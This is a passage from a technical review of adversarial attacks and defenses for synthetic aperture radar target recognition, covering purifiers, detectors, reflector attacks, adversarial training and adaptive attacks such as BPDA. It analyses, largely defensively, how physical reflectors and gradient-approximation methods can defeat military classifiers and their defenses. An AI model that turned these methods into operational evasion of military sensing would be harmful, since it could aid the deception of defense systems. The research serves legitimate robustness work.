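The "VAE" in the name is a variational autoencoder. Instead of one fixed description of the image x, it produces a probability distribution over a short list of numbers u, the latent variables, and rebuilds the image from a random draw of u. The standard loss has two parts:

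‖x − x̂‖² + β · KL(q(u|x) ‖ p(u)).

The first term is the error in the rebuilt image x̂. The second term, weighted by β, measures how far q(u|x) is from a fixed, simple distribution p(u). The second term discourages the network from storing details that do little to improve the reconstruction.

SGCIF-VAE adds four elements to this design:

- **Topological features.** The strong scattering points guide the network toward features that describe how the target's parts are arranged. These should be more stable under attack than pixel values.
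- **Weighted reconstruction.** A weighting mechanism restores spatial structure that the autoencoder lost, which is meant to keep the recognizer's attention on the target.
- **Class-disentanglement variational loss.** This loss separates the information that identifies the vehicle from the information that does not, so that the network can discard the latter.
- **Bi-directional information bottleneck.** Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This term widens the gap between what the latent variables reveal about the input and what they reveal about the reconstruction, which further helps to filter out irrelevant content.

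A perturbation of at most ε per pixel can reverse the brightness order of two points only if they differ by less than 2ε, which is about 6% of the brightness range when ε is 8/255. The strongest points on a vehicle therefore mostly stay the strongest, and their positions don't change, which supports the claim that their arrangement is stable.

The scattering guidance also gives the filter a criterion that does not come from the classifier, namely the positions of strong scattering points. An attacker chooses a perturbation because it pushes the classifier toward the wrong class, so a filter trained only to keep whatever predicts the class could keep the perturbation and discard harmless background.

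SGCIF-VAE's abstract reports over 90% accuracy on MSTAR against weak perturbations and above 60% against stronger ones, but it does not name the attacks or budgets, so the second figure is hard to judge. Wickramasinghe and colleagues' adversarially trained networks kept 75% to 84% accuracy under white-box PGD at 8/255, so 60% at that budget would be a weaker result. At 16/255, 60% could be a strong result, provided that the attacker computed the perturbation through both the reconstruction network and the recognizer.

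### Deciding from small patches

*SAR-BagNet* (2022) ties each decision to small parts of the image, which an analyst can compare with the vehicle's known structure, but it does not use the scattering formula. It modifies ResNet18 so that each output depends on a patch of 19 by 19 pixels. The patch moves one pixel at a time, so a 100 by 100 chip has 82 × 82 = 6,724 overlapping patches. The network scores every patch for every class and picks the class with the highest average score.

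The model was trained on the 15-degree chips and tested on the 17-degree ones, the reverse of the usual order. Its accuracy was 98.25%, slightly below that of ResNet18. Most of its errors on the BMP-2 and BTR-70 were confusions between these two similar carriers. Small patches lack the overall shape that would help tell them apart.

The patch scores form a heatmap for each class. SAR-BagNet averages each heatmap to score the class, whereas most explanation methods only approximate how a network reached its decision after the fact. When the network picks the wrong class, an analyst can therefore find the patches that raised that class's average. For example, the heatmaps showed that the network recognized the D7 bulldozer largely from the ground around it. But an attack that shifts thousands of patch scores slightly may be hard to spot by eye.

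Interpretability helps people check a decision and find flaws in training, but it does not alone stop an attack. SAR-BagNet's published tests include no adversarial attacks. Its successor, SAR-AD-BagNet (2023), builds adversarial defense into the same kind of model and was tested on MSTAR against FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, all of which change pixels. The BagNet approach is also hard to transfer to mainstream networks, because their decisions do not come from separate small patches.

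Small patches limit how far a local change can spread, but this helps little against reflectors. A reflector 7 pixels wide touches 25 × 25 = 625 patches, about 9% of the total. But a tank of 35 by 17 pixels appears in only about 1,855 patches, so a single reflector on it affects about a third of the patches that show any part of the tank. Averaging does not limit how strongly each affected patch can favor the wrong class. It also ignores where the patches are, so a corner response counts the same wherever it appears on the vehicle.

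### Reflectors that fit the physics

Attackers who add reflectors design them with the same scattering formula that the defender fits. According to Lemeire and colleagues, a single scattering center accurately models a metal corner reflector, so matching pursuit will find an added reflector as readily as one of the vehicle's own corners. The fit shows that a real object could have produced the response, but not that the object is part of the vehicle.

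Suppose a network uses the 45 distances between the ten strongest points on a target. If three bright reflectors push three real points off the list, only the 21 distances among the seven remaining points are still correct, and more than half of the distances involve a false point. PIHA could fail in a related way. An isolated reflector might occupy one of the four components, leaving three for the whole vehicle. Because the softmax weights add up to one, any weight the false component gains comes from the others. PIHA's safeguard against uninformative physics might not help, because a bright reflector can look highly informative.

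A reflector can also hide a real scattering center. If both lie in the same resolution cell, their echoes interfere, and moving the reflector about 8 millimeters in range changes reinforcement to cancellation at MSTAR's wavelength. An attacker would struggle to control this because the radar's direction changes as it moves. Peng and colleagues' simulation could not produce the effect because it added the echoes' magnitudes, so a reflector could only brighten the image.

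Focusing a network on the target may make reflectors more effective. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) trains networks to ignore the ground around a vehicle, but raises the concern that highly target-focused models may be more vulnerable to interference on the target itself. *SRAW-Attack* uses the term "negative robustness" for the opposite case, where a network can appear robust because it relies on the background, which an attack on the vehicle doesn't change. A physics-based network that stops relying on the background loses this accidental protection. No published experiment has measured the size of this effect.

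Supporters of the approach can reply that it still makes attacks harder, because someone who could have altered a file has to build metal reflectors and fix them to a vehicle in the right places. That is a real gain against pixel attacks, but it matters little if, as Ye and colleagues argue, attackers would use reflectors anyway.

A network could learn the whole arrangement of a vehicle's scattering centers and treat a corner in the wrong place as evidence of tampering, but this conflicts with the tolerance for variation that scores well in PIHA's tests. Two T-72s can carry different fuel drums and equipment, so a classifier that accepts both has to accept some unfamiliar bright points. A stricter classifier would be fooled by fewer added reflectors, but it would also reject more genuine tanks.

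A reflector brightens and fades as the radar moves around it, which gives the defender another check. A single MSTAR chip covers only about 3 degrees, too little to show this, so the defender would need several views of the same vehicle. A tank's own three-plate corners brighten and fade in much the same way, so the extra views help only if the defender has a model of the vehicle that predicts which corners should be visible from each direction.

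## The case for flagging suspect images

The defenses described so far are meant to identify the vehicle correctly after someone has tampered with the image. A detector has an easier task because it only has to flag that something is wrong, so that the system can withhold its answer and call a person.

Flagging suspect images matters most where a wrong answer does more harm than a delay. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, argues that a model facing an unfamiliar target or severe noise should give a warning instead of a forced answer. The analyst can then compare the chip with earlier images of the same place or ask for another pass from a different direction, which there would be no reason to do after a confident report of a truck.

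Detection can also prevent many errors without improving the classifier. In one of the tests described below, adding three reflectors left a network correct on only 8% of chips. If a detector flagged 80% of the attacked chips, at most 20 wrong answers per 100 chips would reach the user, instead of 92. Some detectors use only the network's outputs, so a developer can add one to a deployed network without retraining it.

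### Detection rate, false alarms and the ROC curve

A detector gives each image a score and flags the image when the score passes a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacked images it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold.

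The area under this curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. The AUC is a convenient summary, but it includes performance at thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that flag half of all clean images.

AUC can also measure how well a classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.868 on clean images and 0.777 under PGD for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Under attack, the network's error rate was 45.6% with no answers withheld. The error rate among released answers, averaged over all possible shares of withheld answers, was 23.6%. Withholding doubtful answers can therefore help even after adversarial training, but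 the network's confidence is less reliable under attack.

### Energy as a measure of how well an image fits

A simple detector could flag images on which the classifier has low confidence. It would miss the many attacks that leave the network confident in a wrong answer. Liu and Owens (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, propose a different score, which they call energy:

E(x) = −T log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T).

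Here fᵢ(x) is the network's raw score for class i, before conversion to confidences, and T is a constant called the temperature. When T is very small, only the largest score counts. Liu and Owens designed the energy score to recognize inputs unlike the training data. On CIFAR-10, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images accepted was 18% lower with the energy score than with ordinary confidence.

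*Energy-Based Adversarial Example Detection for SAR Images* (2022) applies the score to attacked MSTAR chips, with T = 1. The argument for it starts by reading the raw scores as probabilities of an image and a class occurring together:

p(x, i) = exp(fᵢ(x))/Z,

where Z is a constant that is the same for every image. Adding up the classes gives the probability of the image itself, p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, and therefore

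log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z.

An image with high energy fits the training data poorly, whichever class the network assigns to it. Suppose one chip scores 10 for its top class and 0 for each of the other nine, while a second chip scores 4 for its top class and −6 for each of the others. The network's confidence is 99.96% in both cases, because confidence depends only on the differences between scores. The energies are about −10 and −4, so the energy score can separate two chips that have the same confidence.

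However, ordinary training also depends only on the differences between a chip's scores. Adding the same number to every score changes the chip's energy but not its training loss, so training doesn't force a network to give ordinary chips low energy. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether attacked chips have higher energy. On the MSTAR networks they did, although the energies of the two groups overlapped.

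The simpler version of the SAR detector leaves the classifier as it is. Its designers use a small set of clean and attacked chips to fit a threshold that accepts 95% of the clean ones. The second version widens the gap by training the network a little further on the loss

L = L_class + λ · [ max(0, E(x) − E_low) + max(0, E_high − E(x + δ)) ].

L_class is the usual classification loss on clean chips. E_low is the mean energy of the clean chips before this extra training, and E_high is the mean energy of the attacked ones. The first term in brackets penalizes a clean chip only when its energy is above E_low, and the second penalizes an attacked chip only when its energy is below E_high. The extra training used λ = 0.1 and 30 passes through the data, and accuracy on clean chips stayed stable for λ between 0 and 1.

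### Perturbations confined to the target

Work on the energy detector focused mainly on attacks that change only part of the chip, because an attacker reproducing a perturbation in the real world could hardly alter the whole field around a tank. The tests restricted four pixel attacks (FGSM, its iterative version BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner) to three smaller regions: a box of 64 by 64 pixels around the vehicle, the vehicle with its shadow, and the vehicle alone.

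Two older detectors each lost up to nearly 20% of their AUC against Carlini-Wagner attacks as the perturbed region shrank, because a perturbation on the vehicle alone disturbs the network's internal features less. One detector measures how far a chip's internal features lie from the average for its predicted class, scaled by the normal spread. The other compares the distances from a chip to its nearest neighbors among the training chips.

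The energy gap was more stable. Without retraining, the energy detector beat a confidence-based detector by about 10% on average in AUC and in the detection rate at 5% false alarms. With the extra training, it beat the two feature-based detectors in most cases, by the widest margin when the perturbation was limited to the vehicle or to the vehicle and its shadow.

However, against BIM, which is close to PGD, the energy detector worked only when the perturbation was confined to those two smallest regions. The designers suggest that an iterative attack produces chips that fit the training data better. This is worrying because stronger attacks are usually iterative. Detection was also weaker on VGG16 than on ResNet34 or DenseNet121, and on ResNet34 it got worse as the perturbations got smaller.

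Confining the attack also made it less successful, so there were sometimes few successful attacks to detect. The designers scored only attacked chips that had fooled the network, and skipped any attack that succeeded less than 10% of the time because it left too few chips for the extra training. This suggests that they trained the second version on the same kind of attack they tested it on. The simpler version depends less on knowing the attack. Although the smallest region covers only the vehicle, the attacks could still change pixels within it freely, whether or not a reflector could produce the result.

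*DoFA* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses feature attribution to detect attacks, estimating how much each part of the image or its internal features contributes to the answer. A small scanning block gives detailed attributions but creates many pieces to process. DoFA uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the block's size and spacing, balancing AUC against the number of pieces. On FUSAR-Ship, it had a higher AUC than an existing detector under five attacks and needed fewer pieces.

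### Disagreement among sampled networks

*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) tests a detector directly on simulated reflectors, using OTSA, the on-vehicle attack that largely the same group had designed. The classifier is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over values for each weight instead of the single fixed value used in an ordinary network. The distribution is wide where the training data leave the weight uncertain.

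To classify a chip, the program draws a full set of weights at random, runs the network, and repeats this N times. It averages the N outputs to get the final answer. If pₖ is the list of class probabilities from draw k and H is entropy, the alarm score is

I = H( (1/N) Σₖ pₖ ) − (1/N) Σₖ H(pₖ).

This is the epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from not knowing the right weights. Suppose the choice is between a T-62 and a T-72. If every draw gives each tank 50%, the chip is ambiguous but the draws don't differ, so both terms are 0.69 and the score is 0. If half the draws give the T-62 100% and the other half give the T-72 100%, the average output is still 50% for each tank, but each draw has an entropy of 0, so the score is 0.69.

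Ye and colleagues expect attacked chips to score high because an attack tends to push a chip into a region that the training data don't cover, where weights that all fit the training data can produce different predictions. They tested three networks, each on 500 clean chips and 500 attacked ones, with one, two or three reflectors per attacked chip. The attacks reduced A-ConvNet's accuracy from 97.3% on clean chips to 47.7% with one reflector and 8.0% with three.

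The AUC was close to 0.9 in all nine tests. At a false alarm rate of 10%, the detector caught 66% to 86% of the attacked chips, and at 20% it caught 81% to 92%. This is some of the most direct evidence for any defense against reflectors, since the classifier didn't need to be trained on examples of the attack. But OTSA is designed only to change the classifier's answer, and an attacker who knew about the detector would also try to keep the uncertainty low.

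Users decide how many false alarms they will accept, and the program uses 50 clean and 50 attacked chips to pick the threshold that catches the most attacks within that limit. With so few clean chips, a threshold set for 10% false alarms could easily produce 6% or 14% in use.

### Maps that point to reflectors

An alarm alone gives an analyst little to go on, so Ye and colleagues also produce a map of where the reflectors might be. They use guided backpropagation to compute a map Sₖ of the influential pixels for each draw of the weights, then combine the mean S and standard deviation σ at each pixel:

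Ŝ = S/(1 + σ).

A pixel gets a high value if it matters in most draws, and a lower value if its importance varies between draws. The program keeps only the top 10, 50 or 100 pixels. The table shows the percentage of reflectors that these maps identified and the range across the three networks.

| Reflectors per chip | Top 10 pixels | Top 50 pixels | Top 100 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 54.7–73.6 | 81.3–90.7 | 88.7–94.4 |
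| Two | 33.5–50.5 | 63.9–77.9 | 77.3–86.3 |
| Three | 23.5–36.3 | 54.9–67.0 | 68.9–79.6 |

These figures are hard to judge because the paper doesn't define how close a highlighted pixel must be to a reflector to identify it. A simulated reflector covers about 50 pixels and a tank about 600. Ten pixels scattered at random over the tank would touch the reflector nearly 60% of the time, but they would land on its center less than 2% of the time. The maps would therefore be impressive if a pixel has to land on the center.

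The maps also highlight 50 pixels on every chip. On a clean chip that sets off a false alarm, those pixels would fall on the vehicle's own corners or on the ground, and the analyst would have to judge whether they look suspicious. Ye and colleagues don't report what the maps look like in that case. The method isn't meant for attacks that change the whole chip, such as PGD.

### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

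Half the chips in Ye and colleagues' test were attacked. An ROC curve doesn't depend on that proportion, but the meaning of an alarm does. If a share π of all images is attacked, and the detector has detection rate d and false alarm rate a, the share of alarms that are real is

dπ / (dπ + a(1 − π)).

Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector flags 95% of attacked images and 5% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 images, 100 are attacked and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images, so only about 2% of the images it flags are attacked. The table compares this detector with others at the same attack rate.

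| Detector | Attacked images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% detection, 5% false alarms | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 95% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| Bayesian network at 10% false alarms | 66–86 | 9,990 | 0.7–0.9% |
| Bayesian network at 20% false alarms | 81–92 | 19,980 | 0.4–0.5% |

An analyst using the first detector would check more than 50 clean chips for every attacked one. After a few weeks of this, many people would start dismissing alarms without a proper look, including the real ones.

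Still, a detector can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. The analyst reviews 5,090 images instead of 100,000 and sees 95% of the attacks. Only about 1 in 19,000 of the images that the detector passes has been attacked. A larger share of alarms are real where attacks are more common. If an opponent is known to be using reflectors in some area and 1 vehicle in 10 there carries them, 68% of the same detector's alarms are real.

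A second image helps too. If the detector flags the same vehicle again on another pass, and the two results are independent, the chance that the vehicle is carrying reflectors rises from 2% to 27%. But false alarms are independent only if each is caused by something specific to its image. A vehicle that is poorly represented in the network's training data may cause a false alarm on every pass.

Reducing false alarms to 0.1% would make the biggest difference, but MSTAR is too small to show that a detector has done so. The standard test set has 2,425 chips, so the estimate would be based on two or three false alarms.

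### Unfamiliar but innocent targets

Both main detectors measure how much an image differs from the training data, and an image can differ for reasons other than an attack. Liu and Owens introduced the energy score for unfamiliar inputs that nobody had tampered with. Epistemic uncertainty should likewise rise for a vehicle type or viewing angle that was absent from the training data. The clean chips in Ye and colleagues' test all showed the ten known vehicle types, only 2 degrees away from the training angle, so the false alarm rates don't include alarms caused by unfamiliar vehicles or larger changes in viewing angle.

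Some of these alarms are useful. A classifier trained on ten types can't correctly label an eleventh, so it should withhold its answer. But the analyst can't tell from the alarm whether the vehicle is disguised or just of an unknown type. In the example above, suppose that 5% of the vehicles are of unknown types and the detector flags 80% of them. That adds nearly 4,000 alarms, and the share caused by an attack falls to about 1%.

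The rate at which unknown vehicles are flagged depends heavily on which vehicles the network was trained on. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, trained A-ConvNet on some MSTAR vehicle types and treated the rest as unknown. Their method compares the internal features of a new chip with those of training chips from each class. The table shows one version of this method.

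| Known types | Training chips | AUC | Known vehicles accepted | Unknown vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 1,784 | 0.92 | 88% | 87% |
| The same five | 448 | 0.81 | 74% | 82% |
| The same five | 90 | 0.57 | 95% | 8% |
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-234 | 473 | 0.62 | 69% | 52% |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2 | 325 | 0.93 | 95% | 71% |

Swapping the known and unknown types, with about the same amount of training data, lowered the AUC from 0.81 to 0.62. Lee and Kim point out that users can't keep adjusting the threshold to unknown vehicles, because nobody on a battlefield knows in advance which ones will appear.

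Training can make a network better at recognizing unfamiliar images. In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Inkawhich (2023) trained a network to be confident on a few labeled MSTAR chips and to spread its confidence evenly over the classes on about 100,000 other radar chips, most of them showing ships. With 25 labeled chips per type, its confidence separated known vehicles from pure noise with an AUC of 0.995. Without this training, the AUC was 0.213, so the network was usually more confident about noise than about real vehicles. Held-out MSTAR types remained the hardest to recognize as unknown, with an AUC of 0.84.

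Inkawhich then tested the known vehicles from a steeper angle, 30 degrees instead of 15. Their scores fell into the same range as those of the unknown types, so any threshold that caught most unknown vehicles would also flag most of the known ones seen from 30 degrees.

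## Whether protection against pixel changes covers added reflectors

Most results for adversarial training come from networks trained and tested on pixel attacks. Researchers disagree about how much these results matter. Some hold that an opponent can rarely edit the image, so a defense only needs to handle changes that a physical object could produce. Others consider a limit on pixel changes the stricter and more general test. In the most direct SAR experiment, training the same network on either pixel attacks or added reflectors did not protect it against the other.

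### The argument for each test

Ye and colleagues argued for physical changes when they introduced OTSA, and in their later paper on Bayesian detection they call pixel attacks "hardly feasible" because the attacker would have to break into the SAR system. An attacker with that access would have little reason to add a faint pattern, since he could erase the vehicle from the image or change the reported label. Lemeire and colleagues add that limiting the size of a pixel change does not keep the image consistent with the physics of radar. Researchers set such limits partly to keep perturbations invisible to people, which matters less for radar images because people struggle to read them.

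Wickramasinghe and colleagues instead define adversarial robustness as accuracy under PGD within a stated pixel budget, as is common. Such a budget covers every change below a certain size, whatever its cause, whereas a reflector test covers only one device. Tian Ye and Viktor Prasanna worked on both the Wickramasinghe paper and the OTSA paper, so the two views don't always come from different researchers.

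Attack designers have already proposed other devices, including metasurfaces, panels that can alter the phase of an echo. Lemeire and colleagues describe one metasurface attack, SAR-PeGA, which searches for the sequence of phase changes that most closely reproduces a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pixel pattern that fools a network on many images. The technology is still immature, but if it works, an opponent could produce something like a pixel attack without access to the radar's computer.

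It is also unclear whether pixel changes or added reflectors are the stricter test, because the ranking depends on the pixel attack and on how the experimenter matches the sizes of the perturbations. Peng and colleagues tested both on an undefended A-ConvNet. The Carlini-Wagner pixel attack fooled the network on every chip, and three reflectors fooled it on 91.9%. But when they limited PGD's change per pixel to the average change from the reflectors, PGD fooled the network on only 5.3%.

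### A-ConvNet trained on each attack

Peng and colleagues trained one A-ConvNet on ordinary chips, one on chips with SMGAA reflectors, and one on PGD images with ε = 4/255. They then attacked all three. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on reflectors | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One reflector | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
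| Two reflectors | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three reflectors | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

PGD training more than doubled accuracy under PGD but left accuracy against reflectors almost unchanged. Reflector training raised accuracy against reflectors by 38 to 45 points but made the network much weaker against PGD than a network with no adversarial training. Both defenses lowered clean accuracy by less than two points.

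The attack results come from 1,000 chips, so each has a margin of error of up to about 3 points. The gain from 8.1% to 10.9% is therefore small at best. The drop from 41.9% to 13.4% is far too large to be sampling error. However, the results cover only one network and one dataset, and the paper reports no spread over repeated training runs.

The reflector-trained network also faced a much stronger attack in testing than in training. In the tests, SMGAA started with 100 candidate arrangements of reflectors and updated each up to 90 times. Doing this for all 2,747 training chips would take nearly 25 million updates per pass through the data, so Peng and colleagues trained with one candidate arrangement of three reflectors and 20 updates. The test attack could make up to 450 times as many updates per chip. PGD, by contrast, used 20 steps in the tests and apparently in training as well. The 46.3%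 and 86.5% are therefore not a fair comparison of how well a network can learn to resist each attack, and a stronger training attack might improve the first figure.

Training always used three reflectors, but the network also resisted attacks with one or two. It was still confident when it was wrong. When three reflectors caused an error, its average confidence in the wrong class was 80.7%, compared with 91.0% after ordinary training. PGD training lowered the average from 91.0% to 85.3%, even though it barely reduced the number of errors.

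Because SMGAA can place unrealistic reflectors in the radar shadow, the reflector-trained network might do better against reflectors placed only on the vehicle. But a real opponent could fit a brighter reflector than the tests allowed.

Attacks of both kinds tend to turn a given vehicle into the same few wrong classes. The D7 bulldozer, for example, usually becomes a ZIL-131, a ZSU-234 or a T-62. Despite this similarity, the table shows no benefit against one kind of attack from training against the other.

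### Why each training can miss the other attack

In Peng and colleagues' tests, 99% of the energy of three reflectors on an 88 by 88 chip fell within 96 pixels. With an average L2 norm of 3.58, the typical change in those pixels was

√(0.99 × 3.58² / 96) ≈ 0.36,

or about 93/255. This is 23 times the budget of 4/255 used in the PGD training.

Raising the budget to 93/255 (about 0.36) per pixel would not solve the problem. If the grass has a brightness of 0.1 and a scattering center has a brightness of 0.8, an attacker with that budget can turn both into the same gray. The vehicle would disappear from the image, and no classifier could recover it.

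The linear classifier from the earlier sections, whose score a pixel attack can lower by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, helps to explain why one kind of training can even make the other weakness worse. Suppose that an attacker can instead distribute a total change T over any pixels, with no limit on each one. The best choice is the pixel with the largest weight, and the score falls by up to

T · max|wᵢ|.

The three reflectors changed the average pixel by 1.40/255, so T is 7,744 × 1.40/255, or about 42.5. (A real reflector would do less damage than the formula allows, because its response covers several pixels.)

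If every weight in a classifier has a magnitude of 0.01, PGD at 4/255 lowers its score by 1.2, and the reflectors lower it by at most 0.43. If a second classifier uses only 600 pixels on the vehicle, each with a weight of magnitude 0.05, the same PGD attack lowers its score by only 0.47, but the reflectors can lower it by 2.1.

PGD training penalizes the sum of the weights, so it favors the second classifier. This fits the relevance maps described earlier, which shifted from the background to the vehicle after adversarial training. Reflector training penalizes large weights, because they let one bright spot determine the classification. It therefore favors the first classifier, which spreads the decision over many pixels, where PGD's small changes can add up. That could explain why reflector training reduced accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%, although Peng and colleagues did not investigate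 the cause.

The calculation also predicts that PGD training makes reflectors more effective, which did not happen. Unlike a linear classifier, a deep network can respond to combinations of pixels, such as a corner next to a shadow. The linear account therefore shows how the two goals can conflict, but not how strongly they conflict in a real network.

Filtering is another defense that works much better against PGD than against reflectors.

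### Perturbing the signal before image formation

In an earlier study, *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition* (2018), Goodwin, Brown and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried to make adversarial training more realistic by altering the radar signal instead of the finished image. Using simulated radar data, they generated 715 objects of four shapes (cylinders, cones, cylinders with a dome, and hourglasses) and made 1,000 images of each from different positions. Half of the objects had a ring, such as a notch or groove, at a random place along the body.

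The received signal s is a table of complex numbers, one for each frequency and each point along the flight path. For each training image, the program computed a one-step FGSM perturbation of this table and then formed the image from the result:

x′ = g(s + η), with η = ε · sign(∇L) and ε = 0.001.

Here g stands for image formation, conversion to decibels and scaling. The network learned to classify x′ as well as the original image.

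Goodwin and colleagues also tried two kinds of training without attacks. In the first, the network estimated the target's pose, the angle between its long axis and the radar's line of sight, by choosing one of 180 angle ranges. They expected this to produce features that describe the target better. In the second, called similarity embedding, the network learned to produce similar features for images of the same class with similar size and pose, and different features for other pairs.

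The robustness test used DeepFool to find the smallest perturbation that changed each image's classification. The table gives that perturbation's norm as a percentage of the image's norm, so a higher figure means a more robust network.

| Training | Accuracy, % | Smallest successful perturbation, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6 ± 1.1 | 2.01 ± 0.11 |
| Pose | 89.9 ± 0.9 | 2.09 ± 0.06 |
| Similarity | 92.1 ± 1.3 | 2.04 ± 0.08 |
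| Pose and similarity | 91.2 ± 1.3 | 2.04 ± 0.18 |
| Perturbed signal | 87.1 ± 0.6 | 2.13 ± 0.11 |
| Perturbed signal and similarity | 88.9 ± 0.5 | 2.24 ± 0.26 |

Training on perturbed signals increased the smallest successful perturbation by 6%, or 11% when combined with similarity training. These gains are about as large as the uncertainties, so they are weak evidence of a benefit. Pose training had a smaller effect, and Goodwin and colleagues did not combine it with perturbed signals. Because DeepFool changes the finished image, the test measured whether training on perturbed signals helped against pixel attacks. It did not measure resistance to changes in the signal or to an added object.

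Goodwin and colleagues recognized that their perturbations might not match anything an opponent could build. FGSM makes slight changes across the entire signal, whereas an opponent might add a bolt, a groove or an antenna. They planned to develop a generative model that would add realistic structures like these.

Even so, a budget set on the signal can cover reflectors with a much smaller limit per value than one set on pixels. The echo of a small reflector is about equally strong in every sample of the signal, and image formation concentrates it into one bright spot. If the Fourier transform is scaled to preserve the L2 norm, the three reflectors' norm of 3.58, spread over 7,744 samples, comes to about 0.041 per sample, or roughly 10/255. That is close to a common pixel budget, whereas the same reflectors change their brightest pixels by 93/255 or more. But a signal budget large enough for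 reflectors would also allow many patterns that no object could produce, and training against all of them could greatly reduce clean accuracy.

### Training on both attacks

A developer could simply train on both. At each step, the program would compute a pixel perturbation and a set of reflectors for every chip, then train on whichever caused the higher loss:

min_θ E [ max( L(F_θ(x + δ_pixel), y), L(F_θ(x + δ_reflector), y) ) ].

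Peng and colleagues did not try this, and apparently no SAR study from 2025 or 2026 has either. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained only on PGD. Brignac and colleagues tested semantic smoothing against both kinds of attack but did not train the classifier on either.

A useful experiment would train four versions of the same network: one on clean chips, one on reflectors, one on PGD and one on both attacks. Each version would need several training runs, and the two training attacks should use comparable amounts of computation. The tests should include PGD at several budgets and a full search for reflectors on the vehicle. They should also combine the two attacks on the same chip, since a network that resists each alone may fail against both together. Testing with an attack not used in training, such as the broad patches of the speckle-variant attack, would show whether training on both attacks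 also protects against other kinds.

A fifth version could test whether pixel budgets are more general by training on perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 3.6 and no separate limit per pixel. On an 88 by 88 chip, this budget includes three reflectors of average strength. It also includes every perturbation of up to 8/255 per pixel, because those have an L2 norm of at most 2.8. If the network stayed accurate on both clean and attacked chips, a single pixel budget would cover both threats.

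That might be too demanding, because the same budget would let an attacker erase 20 pixels that each have a brightness of 0.8, possibly including the details that distinguish one tank from another. If this version failed but the network trained on both attacks did well, developers would do better to train on specific physical changes and add new devices to the training as opponents adopt them.

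## Whether defenses survive an attacker who knows them

A defense can have high robust accuracy because it works or because the attack was poorly suited to the defense. Researchers usually distinguish these cases with an adaptive attack, which takes the defense into account.

Some researchers consider it too strict to assume that the attacker knows the defense. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, treat an attack that ignores the defense as the practical case and test purifiers in that setting. Their view has some support in radar, where an opponent is unlikely to have a copy of a military classifier, and Peng and colleagues' reflectors were much less successful when computed on a substitute network.

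Secrecy protects an undefended network too, so it should not count in favor of a defense. An opponent can learn the general type of defense from published papers, train a copy on public SAR image chips and attack the copy. A designer also can't know what an opponent will find out during a radar's years in service.

### How an attack can fail on its own

The simplest cause is an attack computed on the undefended network. In the earlier linear example, a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter cut the damage from a perturbation of 4/255 from 1.2 to about 0.24. But an attacker who knows the filter can treat it as part of the classifier. Filtering the image with a symmetric kernel k and then applying the weights w gives the same score as applying filtered weights to the original image (apart from the edges):

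w · (k ∗ x) = (k ∗ w) · x.

The best perturbation now follows the signs of the filtered weights, and the score falls by ε · Σ|(k ∗ w)ᵢ|. If every original weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and neighboring signs are unrelated, the filtered weights have an average magnitude of about 0.0029, and the score falls by 0.35. The filter still blocks most of the attack, but less than the first test suggested.

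A defense can also remove the gradient that PGD needs without making the classifier more robust. Suppose the software rounds every pixel to one of 16 gray levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then never leaves its starting point, and the classifier appears highly robust. But the levels are 0.067 apart, so a change of 4/255 pushes about 24% of the pixels across a rounding boundary, and each of those pixels changes by a full level. The rounded pixels therefore move by 4/255 on average, the same as without rounding, and the score still falls by about 1.2.

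Randomness causes a third kind of failure. A diffusion purifier adds fresh noise every time it runs, so the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. Suppose that, at each pixel, the gradient's mean over many runs is one fifth of its standard deviation. If the values follow a normal distribution, a single run gives the right sign only 58% of the time. Pixel changes in the wrong direction then cancel most of those in the right direction, and a one-step attack does about 16% of the damage it would do if every sign were correct.

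### Building an attack around the defense

The standard remedy for a broken gradient is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forward but replaces the troublesome step T with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Often the approximation is simply the identity, which pretends that T leaves the image unchanged:

∇ₓ L(F(T(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵥ L(F(v), y), evaluated at v = T(x).

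In the rounding example, this gives the attacker the classifier's true weights. The approximation works less well when the defense changes the image a lot. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression leave images nearly unchanged, while diffusion purifiers substantially alter even clean images. BPDA was therefore effective against the first three and much weaker against diffusion purifiers.

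For randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

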